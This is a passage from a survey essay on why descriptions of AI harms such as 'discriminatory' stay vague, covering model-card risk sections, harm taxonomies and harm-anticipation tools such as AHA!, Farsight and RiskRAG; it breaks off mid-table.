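The annotators also recorded how seriously each paper dealt with the unequal effects of algorithms. Forty per cent did not mention any effect on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Of the papers that mentioned them in passing, 37% named the people affected, compared with 76% of those that discussed them in some depth and 89% of those that made them their main subject. These figures mean that at most about 35% of all the papers named a group that AI harms.

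Not every paper needs to name an affected group. A proof that two fairness metrics conflict holds for any two groups with different base rates, so naming the groups would not make it more exact. The low figure is more worrying for papers that warn of unequal effects without saying who suffers them.

Researchers can also name a case without attending to its details. ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk scores was among the works these papers cited most often. Birhane and colleagues found that many of the papers referred to it only briefly, or used its data as a convenient test for a new way of making predictions fairer. Most did not discuss where the data came from, or whether a better prediction program would leave marginalised groups better off. Although the harm was unusually well documented, many of the researchers responded with a technique that could have used almost any dataset.

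### Model cards

A model card should be the easiest place to describe a harm precisely, because it covers one AI model and its author usually knows how that model works. The largest collection is on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) searched the cards in a July 2024 snapshot of the site for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

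| What the cards contained | Number of cards |
|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 |
| A section on risks or a similar subject | 64,116 |
| Substantive information about risks | 9,668 |
| Risk information that did not copy another card | 2,672 |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substantive information, and 96% were exact duplicates. These figures overlap heavily because developers left the template's request for risk details unchanged in 52,983 cards, and identical blank templates count as duplicates. Only about 2% of all the cards (9,668) had substantive risk information, and roughly 7,000 of those repeated information from another card.

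Copying the harms described in the original model's card is sometimes reasonable. Many developers train an existing model a little further, and their version probably inherits its weaknesses. But if someone adapts a general language model to rank CVs, the original card cannot describe the new ways the adapted model might hurt applicants.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract individual risks from the text, and its results agreed with human annotators' on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. Some entries could apply to almost any model, such as warnings that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Developers also reported much more specific problems, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or a bias towards female anime characters.

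A developer can describe exactly what a model does without identifying the harms it could cause. One developer wrote that a video generator "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues objected that realistic faces could lead to many different harms, and that the description does not help anyone prevent them. A bank that wants to stop criminals from impersonating its customers would need to know whether the faces can match a real person and whether they can fool its identity checks.

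The team then compared the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. The table shows how often each of the five largest categories appeared in the cards and in the incidents.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
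| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers mentioned bias often, so inattention does not explain the shortage of useful descriptions. The comparison does not show that they worried about bias too much, because the shares for the model cards count copied text every time it appears, and the incidents depend on what journalists choose to report. Job applicants may never learn that a CV ranker passed them over, whereas victims of deepfake scams usually notice the missing money. The researchers attribute the gap in malicious use to its dependence on human behaviour, which developers find hard to predict.

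Popular models tend to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* reviewed 18 of them in 2026 and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card in January 2026, although the quality was very uneven. A few models get far more downloads than the rest, so a typical user is probably less likely to find a blank card than the 2024 snapshot suggests.

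Documentation looks worse in larger or more mixed samples. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found safety risk assessment entries for under 10% of about 98,000 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% of 100 cards addressed bias and fairness, but often superficially. It seems that a developer can mention bias without giving the reader much to act on.

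### Why the descriptions are vague

Many writers are far removed from the people who will use their work. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out that a single machine-learning technique can have many applications, and that computer scientists are seldom trained to predict social effects. Opt-out rates at NeurIPS fit this explanation. Ashurst and colleagues found rates of 25% for papers on theory, 2% for papers on applications and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

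Developers' distance from how their models are used excuses some omissions better than others. The developer of a speech recognition model cannot know that an employer will use it to score interviews, but can test which accents it transcribes poorly.

Unclear instructions also contributed to the vagueness. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors interpreted the task very differently. Some discussed only benefits, some only the effects on their technical field, and some only possible near-term effects.

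An earlier experiment, which Prunkl and colleagues describe, suggests that some writers lacked knowledge as well as instructions. Owen and Goldberg studied nanoscience researchers who had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects when applying for a British grant. None addressed future effects on society, and most listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. In this case poor understanding seems to have led to poor descriptions, whereas Morley and colleagues proposed the reverse.

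More detailed instructions might not solve the problem. Prunkl and colleagues warn that guidance can be so prescriptive that authors respond with boilerplate. People may also ignore a prompt. Hugging Face's template includes a risk section, but the share of model cards with one fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapted existing models were reusing the original text.

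Describing a harm well also takes time, and researchers get little reward for it. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020, the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement. Companies may also want to play down risks to protect their business or avoid legal liability. The opt-out rates don't support this suspicion, as the rate was lower for papers written entirely by company employees (7%) than for papers written entirely by academics (11%). But the company figure is based on only eight opt-outs, and an author can agree to write a statement and still leave out the most damaging risk.

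### Remedies and the risks they address

Lists of remedies could make up for vague descriptions if they tied each measure to a particular harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 prominent documents that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. It also recorded whether each document linked its measures to risks.

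Seven of the 13 documents explicitly linked their measures to risks, and they supplied 539 of the 831 measures, or about 65%. Two more, with 221 measures, made the link only by mentioning a risk in the description of a measure. The other four, with 71 measures, made no link. Links to risks are therefore more common than one would expect from the complaint about generic responses, but the classification applies to whole documents. Saeri and colleagues found that many individual measures did not specify a risk, which makes them harder to choose between, put into practice or evaluate.

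A measure can also be vague even when it is linked to a risk. One document pairs the instruction to "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk that an AI system will pursue goals that conflict with human goals or values. A company following the instruction would have to decide for itself which goals to look for, how to test for them and what result should stop a release.

The names of common measures can be as unclear as "bias". All 13 documents recommended some form of risk management, but they defined it differently or not at all. In an earlier survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice on the list. "Red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers many methods and threats, with little agreement about who should do it.

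The two largest groups of measures were testing and auditing, with 127, and risk management, with 125. Some of these measures may be more specific than their generic-sounding labels. For example, testing and auditing would include running the paired test on the CV ranker as well as a yearly review of whether a company's AI is "responsible". Some broad measures are also appropriate, because the documents deal mainly with the most capable general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. To find out how many of the 831 measures are generic, someone would have to check whether each one would change if the harm were different.

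## Taxonomies that divide harm into kinds

Someone writing about many AI systems at once can't describe every harm exactly, but can replace "discriminatory" with a narrower term from a harm taxonomy. These taxonomies are ordered lists of kinds of harm, usually with definitions and sub-kinds. Lawyers tried the same approach on another vague word, "privacy", before most research on AI harms began.

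### The precedent in privacy law

In *A taxonomy of privacy* (2006), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove called privacy "far too vague a concept to guide adjudication and lawmaking". People who protest that something violates their privacy often can't explain what is wrong with it, while their opponents can point to free speech, security or business efficiency. Courts and legislators then struggle to see the privacy interest, so cases fail and bills don't pass.

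Morley and colleagues blamed vagueness for generic responses, but Solove, like Clarke, mostly expected vagueness to lead to no response at all. One of Solove's examples does fit the claim about generic responses. The 9/11 Commission recommended that government agencies "safeguard the privacy" of the people whose information they share. An agency could agree to that without learning which of its practices to change.

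Solove pointed out how little the usual examples of privacy violations have in common. A newspaper prints the name of a rape victim, a company sells a list of five million elderly incontinent women, and the government measures the heat patterns in someone's home. He replaced the single word "privacy" with a list of sixteen problems in four groups.

| Group | What someone does | Problems |
|---|---|---|
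| Information collection | Gathers information about a person | Surveillance, interrogation |
| Information processing | Stores, combines or uses it | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion |
| Information dissemination | Passes it on or makes it known | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion |
| Invasion | Interferes with a person's life or choices | Intrusion, decisional interference |

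Narrower terms can reveal harms that a broad word like "privacy" obscures. American courts often treated privacy as secrecy, so they didn't consider anything already visible to the public private. One narrower term is "aggregation", which means combining scattered pieces of information about one person. Someone may not mind a neighbour seeing them drive to a clinic, yet object to a record of everywhere they have driven for months. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, writes that the US Supreme Court finally recognised this problem in its law on government searches in a 2018 case about location data.

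He doesn't show that the judges got the idea from his list, and he criticises a decision they made in 2021. The credit reporting agency TransUnion had falsely labelled people as terrorists in their credit files. The court ruled that people whose files had not been sent to anyone else could not sue, because they had suffered no concrete injury. His list of sixteen problems was fifteen years old by then, but the judges still looked mainly for one of them, disclosure.

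Another law professor, Ann Bartow (2006), complained in *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* that the taxonomy had "too much doctrine, and not enough dead bodies". She thought many of its entries ended in the same mild harm of people feeling uneasy and censoring themselves. The criticism is fair in that terms such as "surveillance" and "secondary use" identify what someone does with information but not what the other person loses. Most taxonomies of AI harm instead name the loss and leave out its cause.

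### Where the categories come from

People who build a harm taxonomy can start from ethical theory, published research, recorded incidents or accounts from those affected. Most use more than one, but their main source influences which harms they notice.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, which presents the HARM66+ list, relies most on theory. Its two authors gathered harms from the literature, sorted them into eleven categories and rated each category against eleven ethical theories. Discrimination falls under "financial or occupational harm", one of the categories with weaker results. The authors judged that five theories, including utilitarianism, treat such harm as directly unethical and the other six only under certain conditions. These ratings are the authors' own readings of the theories. They help to show that people with different moral views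 could accept the categories, but another team could draw up a different list from the same theories. The authors also checked their list against more than 1,500 AI incidents and the harms imagined in 16 works of science fiction.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) draws its taxonomy from research. The team collected 210 articles and other documents and kept 172. Two researchers recorded how each one described harm, and the team then repeatedly grouped and merged the descriptions, reducing fourteen kinds of representational harm to six and eleven themes about allocative harm to two. The team deliberately gave up some detail so that someone with little knowledge of harms could manage the list.

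*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is based mainly on incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and related technologies. A group that included more than 25 volunteers wrote a first version using earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, asked outside experts to comment, and then had several people classify the same incidents. Such a test exposes labels that seem clear but that people apply differently. The group revised the definitions where the answers differed. The final taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 sub-categories.

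The newest method builds categories from what people write about their own experience. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a Google language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model classified 575,000 posts as being about AI harms, reduced them to short phrases such as "API token leaks", and merged similar phrases. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 sub-kinds. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, about 70% of the selected posts were about AI harm. They accepted this error rate because they didn't want to miss unusual complaints. The model fees were about $3,500, low enough for a team to repeat the exercise often.

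### What replaces "discriminatory"

The best-known division, between allocative and representational harms, separates the bank that refuses loans to women from the image generator that draws every nurse as a woman. Shelby and colleagues keep both kinds, along with quality-of-service harms (worse performance for some groups), and add two more:

- interpersonal harms, in which technology damages relations between people, for example by helping a stalker
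- social system harms, such as growing inequality

These taxonomies also divide the older kinds of harm, allocative and representational. An allocative harm can be a loss of opportunity or a loss of money. Representational harms include stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, alienating its members, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as fixed by nature. A search for "lesbian wedding" that returns pictures of straight weddings is an example of erasure. An example of demeaning comes from a 2013 study, which found that online advertisements mentioning arrest appeared more often beside first names common among Black people. Both cases could be called "discriminatory", but the search engine needs to show more pictures of lesbian weddings, while the advertising system needs to show fewer arrest advertisements beside those names.

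Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models in 2022. Its discrimination category separates stereotypes and unfair discrimination, hate speech, exclusionary norms, and worse performance for some languages and groups. A model follows an exclusionary norm when, for example, it writes "women doctors" as though a doctor were normally a man. These terms suit text that a model writes, but they are less helpful for an employer who wants to know why women don't reach the shortlist.

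Abercrombie and colleagues' incident-based taxonomy concentrates on what happened to people. The harms it covers include the loss of basic liberties, as when faulty facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. If the software makes more mistakes on darker skin, another taxonomy might classify the same event as unequal performance. That description would help an engineer more in deciding where to look, though a police chief would learn more from the first about how serious the problem is.

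The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combines the risks from many published frameworks. The version that Rowe and colleagues used has 24 subdomains. Three of them fall under "discrimination and toxicity": unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, exposure to toxic content, and unequal performance across groups. The first covers both the bank and the image generator, which the older division had separated.

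HARM66+ lists "algorithmic discrimination and bias against individual" under financial or occupational harm. This category suggests that the victim loses money or work, which fits the CV ranker. It doesn't obviously fit the image generator, whose pictures may not cause any particular person to lose a job. The entry also uses the word "discrimination" itself, so it gives little help to a reader who wants to know what the word means.

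Rowe and colleagues used Reddit users' complaints to divide algorithmic bias, discrimination and unfairness by setting, with separate entries for differences between demographic groups, automated hiring, the management of gig workers, and recommender systems (software that chooses what to show people). The entry on gig workers has the most posts. Delivery drivers and people paid to label data complained that they could neither predict nor understand their pay. Such a pay system might treat every driver equally badly, so the entry includes unfairness that isn't discrimination in the usual sense.

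The table shows one reasonable way to file the three hiring problems from the earlier example.

| Taxonomy | CV ranker marks women down | Interview software garbles some accents | Job advertisement rarely reaches people over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Allocative harm: opportunity loss | Quality-of-service harm, leading to opportunity loss | Allocative harm: opportunity loss |
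| MIT AI Risk Repository | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal performance across groups | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| HARM66+ | Algorithmic discrimination and bias | Algorithmic discrimination and bias | Algorithmic discrimination and bias |
| Rowe and colleagues | Automated hiring bias | Automated hiring bias | Automated hiring bias, or demographic disparity |

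Every entry is narrower than "AI systems may be discriminatory", but none of the four taxonomies clearly separates all three problems. The number of categories makes little difference. HARM66+ has far more entries than MIT's 24 subdomains, yet it gives all three cases the same label because its detail is in other parts of the list.

Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with MIT's more systematically. Two researchers independently judged whether the Reddit categories covered each MIT subdomain, then settled their disagreements. They counted 13 subdomains as covered, eight as partly covered and three as not covered: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The Reddit taxonomy also included harms that MIT's did not, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and the extra work employees face when managers adopt AI too early.

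All three of MIT's subdomains on discrimination and toxicity counted as covered, but the two lists divide the topic differently. The researchers matched the Reddit entries on demographic disparity and hiring bias to both "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups". A reader who knows only that a complaint concerns hiring bias therefore can't tell which of MIT's two kinds it belongs to, and MIT's label alone doesn't distinguish hiring from policing.

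### From a kind of harm to its causes

"Unequal performance across groups" describes a kind of harm but not its cause. The interview software might garble an accent because its training recordings include too few speakers with that accent. Or there might be plenty of recordings with careless transcripts, or the software might work well in the laboratory but fail on the cheap microphones many of these applicants use. Recording more speech would solve only the first problem. "Opportunity loss" also leaves the cause unspecified, since it covers both a CV ranker that learned from the employer's old decisions and an advertising system that learned from clicks.

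MIT's repository partly deals with this through separate causal labels, which record whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. These labels would distinguish an employer who tells a platform to exclude older people from a platform whose software does so unprompted. But the CV ranker and the interview software would probably get identical labels, because both cause unintended harm once they are in use.

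Rowe and colleagues go further by including a cause in each definition. They told their language model to state what triggers each harm, how it affects people, and where the category ends. For automated hiring bias, the trigger is "AI resume screening tools and automated interview systems utilizing biased training data". The definition of the broader category adds flawed proxy variables (poor substitutes for what one wants to measure) and badly set thresholds. The hospital program used cost as a flawed proxy for illness, so this definition would have led an investigator to look for roughly the right kind of cause.

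These triggers may be unreliable. Rejected applicants who complain on Reddit can seldom see how the software works, and many of them complain that they can't. The language model may have drawn the causes from other text it was trained on. "Biased training data" also covers both the old hiring decisions in the ranker's data and the accents missing from the interview software's data, which need different repairs.

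Pathway models set out each step that leads to a harm. Engineers have used two such methods for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with the event they want to prevent and work backwards, asking at each step what must have happened first. Abercrombie and colleagues note that risk managers in aerospace, defence and health care build such analyses on taxonomies, and that Critch and Russell used a fault tree to classify AI risks to whole societies.

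Suppose an applicant gives a good answer in an interview but loses the job because of their accent. The table traces one possible chain back from the decision.

| Step | What has to happen | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The employer rejects the applicant on the score alone | A recruiter listens to the recording before any rejection |
| Scoring | The scoring program treats a garbled transcript as a poor answer | The program gives no score when the transcript is uncertain |
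| Transcription | The software garbles the answer | The supplier tests each accent and improves the software |
| Training | The supplier's recordings contain few speakers with that accent | The supplier records more of them |

The label "unequal performance" suggests only the last two remedies, and both depend on the supplier. The chain also shows that the employer could protect applicants this week by having a recruiter listen to the recordings, if the recruiter understands the accent and judges it fairly. Investigators can also check each step. If the scoring program already ignores uncertain transcripts, the explanation is wrong and they have to look for another cause.

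Pathway models have weaknesses too. An analysis that looks for failures may miss the CV ranker, which accurately does what its makers trained it to do. Shelby and colleagues add that taxonomies of system failures often give little help in anticipating who will be harmed. A chain can also impose an order that events don't follow. Bartow made this objection to Solove's list, which places aggregation before identification, as if a company first builds a profile and then finds out whose it is. A company may equally well notice a wealthy person and then start collecting facts about them. Outsiders will often lack the information to draw the chain at all, and a label may then be the most exact description available.

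### Categories that overlap

Many harms belong to several kinds at once. About 80% of the documents that Shelby and colleagues read described more than one type, and they accept that their categories have grey areas. They advise considering several kinds for each system instead of looking for the single correct one. Rowe and colleagues likewise let one post have several labels. Even so, when two researchers separately checked the labels on 60 posts, they agreed only about 72% of the time on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were right.

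HARM66+ aims for categories that exclude one another. It tests each category by asking whether removing it would leave some harm that the others could not express. Every category passed, which shows that none is redundant but doesn't rule out overlap, because two categories can share many harms while each also contains some that the other lacks. The harm to a woman whom the CV ranker passes over might fit algorithmic discrimination, economic insecurity or economic inequality, three separate entries in the same category.

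How much overlap between categories matters depends on the taxonomy's purpose. A design team that uses a taxonomy to think of possible harms loses only a little time if it comes up with the same harm under two entries. A regulator who counts incidents needs stricter rules, because one rejected applicant could appear in the statistics three times. Overlap can also encourage people to include everything. Bartow feared that cautious lawyers would treat the privacy taxonomy as a shopping list and produce long, repetitive claims. A company could do the same with AI harms by ticking every box in a risk assessment, and an engineer would learn no more from it than from "AI systems may be discriminatory".

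The category a harm is placed in can also determine who deals with it. María Angel and Ryan Calo argue in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024) that Solove's approach has left privacy scholars unable to say what counts as a privacy problem. One of their examples is Facebook withholding financial services advertisements from women and older users, which people have treated as a privacy issue. A privacy regulator might give users more control over their data, but the women might still not see the advertisements. Angel and Calo suggest that the civil rights division of the US Department of Justice knows more about discrimination than the Federal Trade Commission, which may be better placed to handle privacy.

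Solove replies that strict boundaries do more damage than loose ones, because courts already ignore harms that don't fit their narrow idea of privacy. He also warns against separating related problems, saying that personal data often became harder to protect when organisations split data security from privacy in the early 2000s. Both sides have a point about the Facebook case. Privacy experts may help to explain what happened, because the platform used personal data to decide who saw the advertisements. But a remedy for the excluded women has to change who sees those advertisements. Filing the case under both headings would be safer than choosing one, as long as neither agency assumes the other is handling it.

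### Harms that are not on the list

A taxonomy can make people less likely to notice the harms it omits, as Shelby and colleagues say of their own. Theirs should free a team from relying on whatever harms its members happen to think of, but it may also limit their imagination. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic and largely reflect European and North American views, so the taxonomy may miss harms that scholars hadn't yet described.

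Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of their collection, on grief over the loss of an AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o permanently. Once the harm has a name, it is fairly easy to think of possible remedies, such as giving notice, phasing a model out gradually and letting users keep their conversations.

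Social media posts also give an incomplete picture of harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The method favours common complaints, because the researchers passed only the most frequent phrases to the model. Their collection contained some posts about the concentration of power, for example, but too few to form a category. People also have to know about a harm before they can post about it. A driver whose pay has fallen can report it, but someone over 50 who never saw a job advertisement doesn't know there is anything to report. The large number of complaints from gig workers is therefore weak evidence that they suffer more discrimination than job applicants.

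The usual reply is that nobody should treat a taxonomy as finished. Solove describes his categories as a snapshot of a changing subject. Abercrombie and colleagues designed theirs so that people could extend it, and Rowe and colleagues suggest using social media to check expert lists for gaps. This answers the objection only if someone updates the list, and an organisation that copied one into its risk assessment form in 2022 may still be using that version.

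### Rewriting a general list for schools

General lists of harms can also mislead people in a particular line of work. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that each sector has its own values, which affect how serious a harm is and sometimes what counts as a harm. They borrow "vernacularize" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities adapt human rights to their own circumstances. The community decides what the general idea means locally, which involves more than translation.

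Kennedy and Vargas Campos use education as their example. Schools may restrict speech and watch people more closely than society normally allows, but they also try to give students a safe place to make mistakes. Learning depends on trust between students and teachers. The general category of misinformation harms covers false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. Kennedy and Vargas Campos rewrite it for schools as "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms", which include answers that look correct but rest on reasoning that experts have rejected.

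They then trace the effects at three levels. A student may do badly on a test because an AI system taught them something false or marked their work wrongly. The student may then fail the class, face punishment at home, or fall out with a teacher. In the long run, people may trust schools less and students may leave unprepared for work. The general definition of misinformation includes none of this. The rewritten version also includes harm to the teacher, whom parents and administrators are likely to blame for the software's mistakes.

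A similar exercise would help with "discriminatory". Kennedy and Vargas Campos mention critics who say personalised teaching software has sometimes widened the gap between students in remedial classes and everyone else, by putting the two groups on separate tracks that diverge over time. A general taxonomy might call this opportunity loss, but a teacher would want to know that the harm grows each term and that the time to intervene is before the groups are studying different material.

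But local wording isn't always more exact. One of the rewritten harms is that "trust in formative ideology (pedagogy) is degraded", which few teachers could test for. The first level also combines bad teaching with bad marking, although a school would fix them differently. The two authors wrote the example themselves and offer it as one plausible result, so it doesn't show what a real group of students and teachers would produce. They admit that communities with bad experiences of research may not want to take part, and that the full process takes time and money. Schools with small budgets may therefore be the least able to write a list that suits them, although they have the most to gain from one.

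### When to split a category

A taxonomy can soon become too long to use if every sector adds its own entries. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, advises organisations that build chatbots and other applications on language models. It recommends splitting a category only if the parts need different mitigations. Extra distinctions make a list harder to maintain and achieve little if the same measure deals with all of them.

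The agency's own taxonomy has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It divides hateful content by severity, because discriminatory language might lead to a warning and outright hate speech to an immediate ban. It also divides specialised advice into fields such as law, finance and medicine, so that the agency can choose which tests to give a chatbot. A chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical subjects, so the agency wouldn't give it the tests for medical advice. In practice, Goh and colleagues therefore split a category when its parts need different remedies or different tests.

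By this rule, "opportunity loss" is too broad a category for the hiring example. The CV ranker needs a new training target and the job advertisement needs a different way of choosing its audience, so an employer should list the two harms separately. If the interview software garbles ten accents because the supplier lacks recordings of them, one recording programme can deal with all ten, so by the same rule they need only one category.

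People can apply the rule only to harms whose remedies they roughly understand. Before anyone had examined the hospital program, no one could have known that a biased prediction target and a missing group in the training data needed separate entries. Merging categories too early can also hide who is being hurt. Retraining the CV ranker might remove its penalties for both women and older applicants, which would justify a single entry under the rule. The employer would still have to measure the two groups separately, because the new version might treat women fairly but still mark down everyone over 50.

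## Tools for stating harms precisely, and tests of whether they work

A team can use a taxonomy to see that a CV ranker might cause opportunity loss, but it still has to work out who would lose which opportunity, and how. Researchers have built tools that break this task into smaller questions, and some use a language model to draft the answers. The researchers' experiments with these tools give some evidence on whether a more precise description of harm changes what people do next.

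### Crossing people with errors

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, presented a method for anticipating the harms of an AI system before anyone builds it. The user starts with a short description of where and how an organisation would use the system, for example to decide which job applicants are qualified. The method then has five steps:

1. A language model suggests the people and organisations the system might affect. For hiring, these include the applicant, the applicant's family, other applicants, the hiring manager and the system's developers.
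2. The user chooses some problematic behaviours, such as rejecting a qualified applicant or accepting an unqualified one.
3. The program makes a grid with a row for each affected party and a column for each behaviour.
4. For each cell, the program writes a short, unfinished story addressed to "you". In one, you are an applicant, the system has wrongly decided that you are not qualified, and you may be harmed because...
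5. Crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) and a language model finish the sentence.

The user then reviews the results. The stories use "you" because crowd workers in early trials seemed to engage more with them than with stories about somebody else.

A writer can't easily finish such a sentence with "the system may be discriminatory", because the story already specifies the system, the person and the error, and the writer has to supply a loss. But the story needn't explain why the system made the error, how likely the error is, or whom the applicant should be compared with. An engineer could learn what a rejected woman loses without learning that the CV ranker copied the employer's old preference for men.

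Buçinca and colleagues tried the method on five uses of AI: hiring, lending, diagnosis, moderating online posts and monitoring employees' messages. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. That figure doesn't measure how precise the answers were. Their list of harm types for all five uses includes an entry for "underspecified or repeated harm", so some answers were still vague.

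Changing the error changed the harms people described in three of the five cases. They more often described groups being demeaned or stereotyped when the moderation system missed toxic posts, and lost resources or opportunities when it wrongly flagged harmless ones. Whether the error happened once or repeatedly made no detectable difference, though the only sign of repetition in some stories was "posts" instead of "a post".

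The researchers also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. All nine found suggested harms that seemed sensible and that they thought they would have missed. One had overlooked the stress on human moderators and said, "I should have thought about them." But another worried that a team would spend its time sorting through a huge list of harms, and some wanted teams to think for themselves before they saw any suggestions.

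Several of the specialists asked for help with remedies, and one wanted to click on a harm and see a suggested remedy. Buçinca and colleagues had left remedies out on purpose. They cite brainstorming research that favours collecting many ideas before settling on any, and one specialist told them that product teams tend to think of a harm together with its remedy. A team that works this way may never write down a harm it cannot remedy, so it is sensible to keep the two apart. However, this means the study cannot show whether precise descriptions of harm lead to better remedies.

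### Prompts inside the programming tool

Many people build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model, and they may never read a separate ethics guide. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing instructions.

Farsight puts a warning symbol beside the instructions. It finds news reports in the AI Incident Database about similar applications. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, who could be affected and what harm they could suffer. The user can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, suggests only one affected party for each use.

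The researchers tested both versions with 42 people at one large technology company. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised with a tool on a program that detects toxic text, and finally spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people practised with Farsight, 14 with Farsight Lite and 14 with a document that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. For every harm, participants had to write down who would suffer it and how.

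On average, people who had practised with Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on their second unaided attempt than on their first. Those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each group improved on its own first attempt and did not test the groups against each other, but the gap between the Farsight groups and the document group is large. In a separate comparison, participants found about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the document, though they could include harms written by the language model.

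A longer list of harms may still be vague. Seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of the harms, and neither score changed significantly. But the raters barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Nobody scored how precisely each harm was described.

Recordings of participants thinking aloud give more information about how precisely they described harms. Before using a tool, most started from a technical fault, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started from a person with a purpose, such as a student using the summariser for homework, and asked what could go wrong for that person. All three tools encouraged this, Farsight most. Someone who starts this way has already specified a user and a situation, both of which are missing from "AI systems may be discriminatory".

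Farsight offered no remedies. Some participants proposed specific measures for the toxicity detector, such as letting people appeal when it removed their posts. One said they might reconsider whether to build the feature at all. Others felt overwhelmed, and one said that knowing about possible misuse added to their anxiety because "I can't do much about it". A clear account of a harm doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know how to prevent it or lacks the power to. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources.

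### Risks with remedies beside them

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, who found that most risk sections in model cards were copies, also built a tool for writing better ones, described in *RiskRAG* (2025). It looks up the risk sections of similar models and reports of real incidents. A language model rewrites these as short statements with a verb, an object and an explanation. It then matches each risk to a likely use of the model being documented and to measures that might reduce the risk.

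The fixed format doesn't guarantee an exact statement. One risk the program lists for a text generator is "violates fairness in recruitment by giving false positive results". The setting and the type of error are clear, but a false positive in recruitment would normally mean that the software accepted somebody unsuitable, and it isn't clear why that is unfair or to whom. "Fairness" is as open to interpretation here as "discriminatory" is in the original example.

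In the first of two trials, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a language model for a hiring chatbot. Each developer worked once from a RiskRAG report and once from the risk sections of an ordinary model card. The researchers chose models whose cards had fairly full risk sections, which made the test harder than a comparison with a typical blank card. The developers gave RiskRAG 4.08 out of 5 for offering clear ways to reduce risks and the cards 3.08, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. For relevance to the hiring task, they gave RiskRAG 4.27 and the cards 4.04, too close to show a real difference, although tying risks to particular uses was one of the tool's main aims.

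In the second trial, participants chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to produce subtitles, and explained their choice. They then read about a real incident involving similar software, along with a RiskRAG report or the original risk sections, and could change their minds. Three of the researchers scored the final explanations. The table compares explanations written with RiskRAG with those written from the ordinary cards.

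| Participants | Risks identified | Remedies proposed | Quality of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
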